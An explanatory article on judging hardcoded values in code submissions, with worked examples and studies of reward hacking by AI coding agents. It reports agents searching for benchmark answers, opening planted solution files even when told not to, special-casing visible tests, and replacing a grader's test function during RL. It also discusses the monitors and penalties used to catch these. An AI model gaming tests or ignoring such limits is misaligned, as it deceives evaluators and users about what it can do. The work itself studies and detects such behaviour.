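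The rates depend on the setup. Jain notes that agents tried to hack more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, and that GPT models' scores generally fell less when Cursor restricted access. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, although its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the benchmark's successor as "harder-to-game" in its title.

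In Cursor's audit, the answers were available to any agent that looked. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the answers to see whether models would still search for them. Eight models each attempted 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three attempts per task. On 18 of the tasks, at least one model searched for the answer, and nearly every model did so at least once. The two tasks on which no model searched were among the easier ones.

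Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, did something suspicious on only one task, and Gui thinks even that was ordinary work. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in earlier ones. This conclusion is too broad, since Cursor found frequent lookups by the same model. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gui's agents had no internet access, could not edit files, and worked on different tasks from Cursor's.

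Gui's counts also depend on what he considers cheating. He treats routine browsing of a project's history as honest, but counts some searches of installed software as cheating even though they could be innocent. An attempted lookup also doesn't prove that the submitted code came from somewhere else. One model remembered that a fix existed, tried and failed to download it, and then worked out a repair from the code. Gui believes that models learned to search during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but his experiment can't confirm it because he tested only finished models.

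### How to trace a value

The simplest way to check whether hardcoded values came from the tests is to look for numbers and strings that appear in both the code and the tests, as Yao and colleagues do in TestJack. Some values will match even though they weren't copied from the tests. For example, every number in a correct list of month lengths will also appear in a complete set of tests for it.

This method also misses answers that the code doesn't store directly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) reports 1,843 hardcoded constants that a detector could find. It also describes 792 functions that computed an answer by fixed arithmetic on the problem's number, without using the problem's content. Those answers had no source, but arithmetic can also hide a copied value. For example, a search for 7919 would not find `if n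 + 1 == 7920`.

Another method is to log which files the agent opens. This shows what information the agent had, but not whether the agent used it. The log can also be incomplete. If a failing test prints "expected 10, got 7", the agent learns the answer without opening the test file.

Evaluators can make logs more informative by planting answers where an agent might find them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in text-based games such as Wordle, hiding a file that contained the solution and recording every time a model read it. GPT-5.4 never read the file, while Grok 4.1 Fast read it in 56.3% of its runs. The average across 12 models was 12.7%.

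*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks, adding a folder with the reference solution and the tests. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files on 34.5% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%. With an instruction not to access solutions or tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to zero. Gemini still opened the files on 16.3% of the tasks when the prompt expressly prohibited reading that folder.

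The researchers call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking because an agent could cheat without touching the planted files. But the rates could also be too high. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* acknowledges that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and the note in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the files but includes no instruction to leave them alone.

In one run on the computing tasks, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution and matched its own code to it. It told the user this in its final report and offered to start again without the file. The user could then decide whether to accept the code, but the result still didn't show whether the model could solve the task unaided. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise defines cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model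 understood.

Planting a deliberate mistake in the answer file would show whether the agent used the file or only read it. If the file for the prime task listed several composite numbers as prime, and the submitted table had the same errors, the agent almost certainly copied them. The evaluator should avoid numbers such as 561, which a well-known faulty test based on Fermat's little theorem also accepts as prime. An agent that checked the file before copying it would escape detection.

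ImpossibleBench applies the counterfactual form by changing the expected outputs. When Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on that benchmark, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, where most problems have an honest solution, the same four models cheated at most 2% of the time.

The difference suggests that these models will follow a test over the specification when the two conflict, but rarely need to on ordinary problems. Changing the tests' expected outputs also fails to detect solutions copied from elsewhere, because an agent that submits a project's published fix could submit the same fix regardless of those outputs.

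### Objections to the criterion

Sample tests are often part of the specification. In a transcript from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a small model had to write a function that combines a list and a string into one tuple. It reasoned that it only had to handle "two specific cases", wrote code that returned a hardcoded answer for each, and failed the hidden tests. It may have been gaming the visible tests or may have mistaken them for the whole task. Some prompts suggest that the visible tests are the whole task. One in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) includes the line "These are the only tests I care about."

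If the specification doesn't set the number of decimal places to print, an example is a good source for it, and the code should change if the example does. The counterfactual form therefore applies only where the specification already determines the answer. When the programmer does rely on an example, they should usually take a rule from it, such as "print one decimal place", and apply that rule to other inputs. Storing the example's answer is enough only if the user doesn't need any others.

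Fixing a bug because a test failed is also normal. Suppose a test at n = 1 fails and the programmer adds `if n < 2: return False` to the trial-division program. The test prompted the change, but the new rule comes from the definition of a prime and also corrects the answer for 0. If the test had wrongly expected True, a careful programmer would have checked the definition and kept False. The counterfactual form allows for this because it changes the expected output, not whether the test exists.

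*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* describes a fix that fails this standard. GPT-5.5 worked out a nearly correct rule for a contest problem, found that one visible test contradicted it, and added a branch for exactly that input. The branch corrected one answer but left the faulty rule in place for every other input. Such hardcoding was rare in this study. A language model screened the solutions from all the models and programming languages, and the researchers confirmed only two cases, both by GPT-5.5 on this problem.

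Information the model remembers from training is harder to deal with because it leaves no record in the file log, and changing the expected outputs may not affect what the model recalls. A model may know that 7919 is the thousandth prime, much as a person might, or it may remember a benchmark's published answers. Gui counts recall as honest because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins. That is reasonable when judging the model's conduct, but a remembered fix doesn't show that the model could repair an unfamiliar bug. To test that, evaluators need tasks with unpublished solutions.

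A reviewer could ask the model where a value came from, or read its reasoning, but either may be unreliable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain access-control decisions whose true reasons a program could calculate. One version of the reward checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient to determine the decision. That reward reached 0.940 while the accuracy of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the model learned to add irrelevant reasons, in one example citing eight features when only three mattered. The experiment didn't involve code, but a model could similarly learn to write convincing comments about where its constants came from.

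A reviewer can still check a comment about a value's source. If the comment says that a script generated the table of primes, the reviewer can read the script, run it, and compare its output with the table. An author who copied the table from the answer file and wrote the script afterwards would also pass this check, but the table would then have a source other than the answer file.

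## Judging a submission that contains hardcoded values

A reviewer who finds a stored value or a special case in a submission can work through six steps:

1. Write down the input domain, and whether the grader scores correct answers, speed or both.
2. Find out what the special path depends on, such as the input, the hardware or a library version.
3. Remove the special path and rerun the tests. If that would leave nothing to run, compare the stored values with the right answers instead, on the whole domain if it is small enough.
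4. Change the tested inputs slightly and check the answers. If speed counts, time the program on the changed inputs too.
5. Trace the constants, and the choice of which inputs get special treatment, to the specification, a derivation, a measurement or the tests.
6. Check whether the author claims to have finished, since a temporary constant is acceptable in unfinished work.

Steps 3 and 4 come before step 5 because they usually take seconds and their results are hard to dispute, since a failure gives the author a specific input to rerun. Tracing a constant may require the transcript or the project's history, and careful reviewers can still disagree about what the author was thinking. Running the program can also make a constant's source less important, as it did for the copied table of primes.

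There are four possible verdicts on finished work:

- Legitimate: the program meets the specification, and its test results, including any timings, are a fair guide to how it performs on other inputs.
- Honest but wrong: the program fails somewhere in the domain because of a mistake unrelated to which inputs the tests use.
- Heuristic solution: the program has a real method that is right on many inputs, but the method can't solve the stated problem in general.
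- Test special-casing: the program treats inputs differently because they appear in the tests.

A small correction is usually enough to repair an honest mistake, while a heuristic solution needs a different method.

### Six submissions

The first task is to count the ones in the binary form of a whole number from 0 to 15. The visible tests use 0, 7 and 15.

```python
ONES = [0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 4]

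def count_ones(n):
    return ONES[n]
```

Every input uses the table, so the reviewer can't remove it. Comparing all 16 entries with Python's `bin(n).count("1")` takes one line of code and finds no errors. The program is legitimate, and would be even if the tests had covered all 16 numbers.

The second task is to return the factorial of n for n from 0 to 20, with tests at 0, 5 and 10.

```python
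FACT = [1, 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5040, 40320, 362880,
        3628800, 39916800, 479001600]

def factorial(n):
    return FACT[n]
```

The table ends at 12, so the program stops with an error for 13 to 20. But it gives the right answers for 1, 6 and 11, which the tests leave out, so the author didn't fit it to the tests. The table probably ends at 12 because 12! is the largest factorial that fits in 32 bits. The program is a good-faith attempt with a bug. It would be test special-casing if the table held only the answers for 0, 5 and 10.

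The third program uses an invented library called `datelib` to read the month from a date. It has to work with every version of the library from 2.3 onwards, and the tests run on 2.3.1.

```python
def month(text):
    m = datelib.parse(text).month
    if datelib.__version__ == "2.3.1":
        m += 1    # this release counts months from 0
    return m
```

The branch is a legitimate workaround, even though every test fails without it. Its guard checks the library version and ignores the date, and the code also gives correct answers for other dates and with version 2.3.2. The library's bug tracker confirms the fault, which explains both the version number and the added 1. A guard that checked for the name of the grader's computer would have passed the same tests without correcting the result for other users.

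The fourth program has to say whether an outdoor photo was taken in daylight. There are 20 visible photos.

```python
def daylight(pixels):    # brightness values from 0 to 255
    return mean(pixels) > 97
```

The author tried every whole number as the threshold and kept 97 because it classified all 20 photos correctly. The code has no special-case branch to remove. Slightly cropping those photos changes none of the answers, but on new photos the program classifies a floodlit stadium as day and a forest in heavy rain as night. No threshold can fix both errors, because the stadium photo is brighter than the forest photo.

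The program is a heuristic solution. The threshold of 97 came from the tests, but the task didn't specify one, so the author had to get it from examples. A single threshold, like a solver's restart interval, also holds too little information to store the test answers. The program would be legitimate if the specification had asked for 90% accuracy and the program had reached that on a fresh set of photos.

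The criteria disagree about the fifth program, which computes Fibonacci numbers. The tests use 10, 20 and 40.

```python
def fib(n):
    if n == 40:
        return 102334155
    return n if n < 2 else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

Without the branch, every answer stays the same, but the test at 40 takes 331 million function calls instead of one. The program also gives the right answer for 39, after about 205 million calls. Generalization is a reason to accept the program, because all its answers are correct, but provenance is a reason to reject it, because the author had no reason to single out 40 except the tests.

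As with the prime program's branch for 7919, the verdict depends on whether speed counts. The program is legitimate if the grader checks only the answers and sets no time limit. If the grader times the program, the branch is test special-casing, though the author could still defend it with records showing that users mostly ask for the 40th number.

The last task is to convert whole numbers from 1 to 3,999 into Roman numerals. The tests use 4, 9 and 58.

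```python
def roman(n):
    if n == 4: return "IV"
    if n == 9: return "IX"
    if n == 58: return "LVIII"
    return ""
```

Without the three branches, the program returns an empty string for every input and fails every test. Even with them, it is wrong for 5, 10 and 57. The author calls the converter complete in the closing message, so this is test special-casing. Changing the inputs is a better check here than searching the code for strings shared with the tests, because a correct Roman numeral converter would probably contain "IV" and "IX" too.

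### When most submissions are honest

Even an accurate checker can produce many false flags if special-casing is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 10,000 submissions are special-cased, and that a checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| All others | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

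Of the 288 flags, 98 are false, or about one in three. If 20% of submissions were special-cased, only about one in 25 of the same checker's flags would be false.

A false-flag rate of 1% is realistic for short contest programs, since GPT-5 achieved about that in EvilGenie, but it may be optimistic elsewhere. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested four language models as judges on 1,577 answers to coding problems, where cheating meant replacing the grader's test function. The most accurate judge, Kimi K2.5, caught 87.1% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the other answers. If only 2% of submissions were cheating, nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false.

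A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reviewer reruns the 288 flagged programs on altered inputs, and that this clears 90% of the honest ones and 5% of the special-cased ones. About 10 false flags and 180 correct ones would remain, so about one flag in 20 would be false.

### Penalizing flagged solutions or leaving them out

During reinforcement learning, developers also have to decide what to do with a flagged solution. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares two options. A penalty lowers the solution's reward, so training makes similar solutions less likely. Screening leaves the solution out of the training step.

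In one study, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 992 programming problems. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The model could cheat by defining its own version of the grader's test function, which replaced the real one. Some replacements checked nothing, and others checked only a few hardcoded answers. The study is therefore mainly about tampering with tests, not hardcoding in the solution.

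Without countermeasures, the trained model cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems. The researchers tried penalties and screening with flags of varying accuracy, training three models for each combination. They could identify cheating exactly by running the real tests, and simulated less accurate flags by reversing some of the resulting labels. They also flagged cheating with a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a language-model judge.

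| Source of the flags | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| True labels with some reversed | 90% | 15% cheating on average, and one run of three learned to cheat | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% cheating | One run of three learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | About 50% | Some protection | Two runs of three learned to cheat |

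Accuracy didn't reliably predict whether a run would learn to cheat. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40% to 60%, so three runs per combination are too few for a precise comparison.

The effect on coding ability was clearer. With true labels, both methods produced models that coded better than those trained without the loophole. Less accurate flags reduced the gain, and with the language-model judge both methods significantly harmed coding performance. With equally accurate flags, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The researchers suggest that a misplaced penalty can discourage harmless parts of the code because it applies to the whole solution.

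The penalty of 3 points was also too small in the 90% run that learned to cheat. If the checker catches a fraction r of the cheating and the penalty is p, the average reward for cheating is:

3.5 − r × p

With r = 0.9 and p = 3, the average is 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so cheating still scored higher on average whenever the model couldn't solve the problem. A penalty of 4 would reduce the average to −0.1, but each false flag would then also take 4 points from an honest solution.

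The 2026 study ran each arrangement ten times and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. This time, screening with true labels failed in four of the ten runs. A solution was labelled as cheating only if it replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Correct solutions that replaced the function stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the model kept practising the replacement.

Wong and colleagues also describe a run in which nearly all the flags were false. The penalty grew with the probe's suspicion score, so the model kept losing points for honest attempts. After about 250 steps, it began to submit valid but useless programs, such as a function that just returned its input. The probe did not flag these, so they scored higher than penalized attempts, and the share of correct solutions fell to zero. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed in this or a similar way, but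 the rate was 40% in one setup that doubled this kind of penalty.

### What false flags could teach a model

Neither study penalized lookup tables or fast paths, so the effect of penalizing them can only be inferred, but the GRPO formula gives some idea of it. Suppose a model writes eight correct programs for a task, and a judge wrongly flags the only one that uses a table, cutting its reward from 1 to 0. That program gets an advantage of about −2.65, and the other seven get about +0.38 each.

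Without the flag, all eight rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing about correctness from the step. On tasks that a model already solves reliably, a false flag can therefore be the only thing it learns from. Cheating also gains little on these tasks, so a larger share of the flags will probably be false. Screening does less damage here, because the seven remaining rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the step.

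If a judge consistently distrusts long tables, its mistakes won't average out, and the model could learn to avoid such tables. It might recompute every CRC-32 entry for each byte, or leave out a fast path that users need. It might also keep the table but disguise it as arithmetic, or delete the comment explaining where the values came from. Reviewers would then find it harder to trace the constants in any program, whether it is legitimate or overfitted to the tests.

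A cautious developer could penalize only programs that are right on a tested input and wrong on a slightly altered one, and screen out other flagged programs until somebody reviews them. Honest mistakes and heuristic solutions that fail a test already earn no reward for correctness, so they need no further penalty. The `fib` program would not be penalized because all its answers are right. If a reviewer then cleared it because speed didn't count, it would earn the full reward. The four failed screening runs suggest that giving it the full reward could be a mistake, since rewarding a pointless branch for a tested input may teach the model to add one when it has no working fallback.
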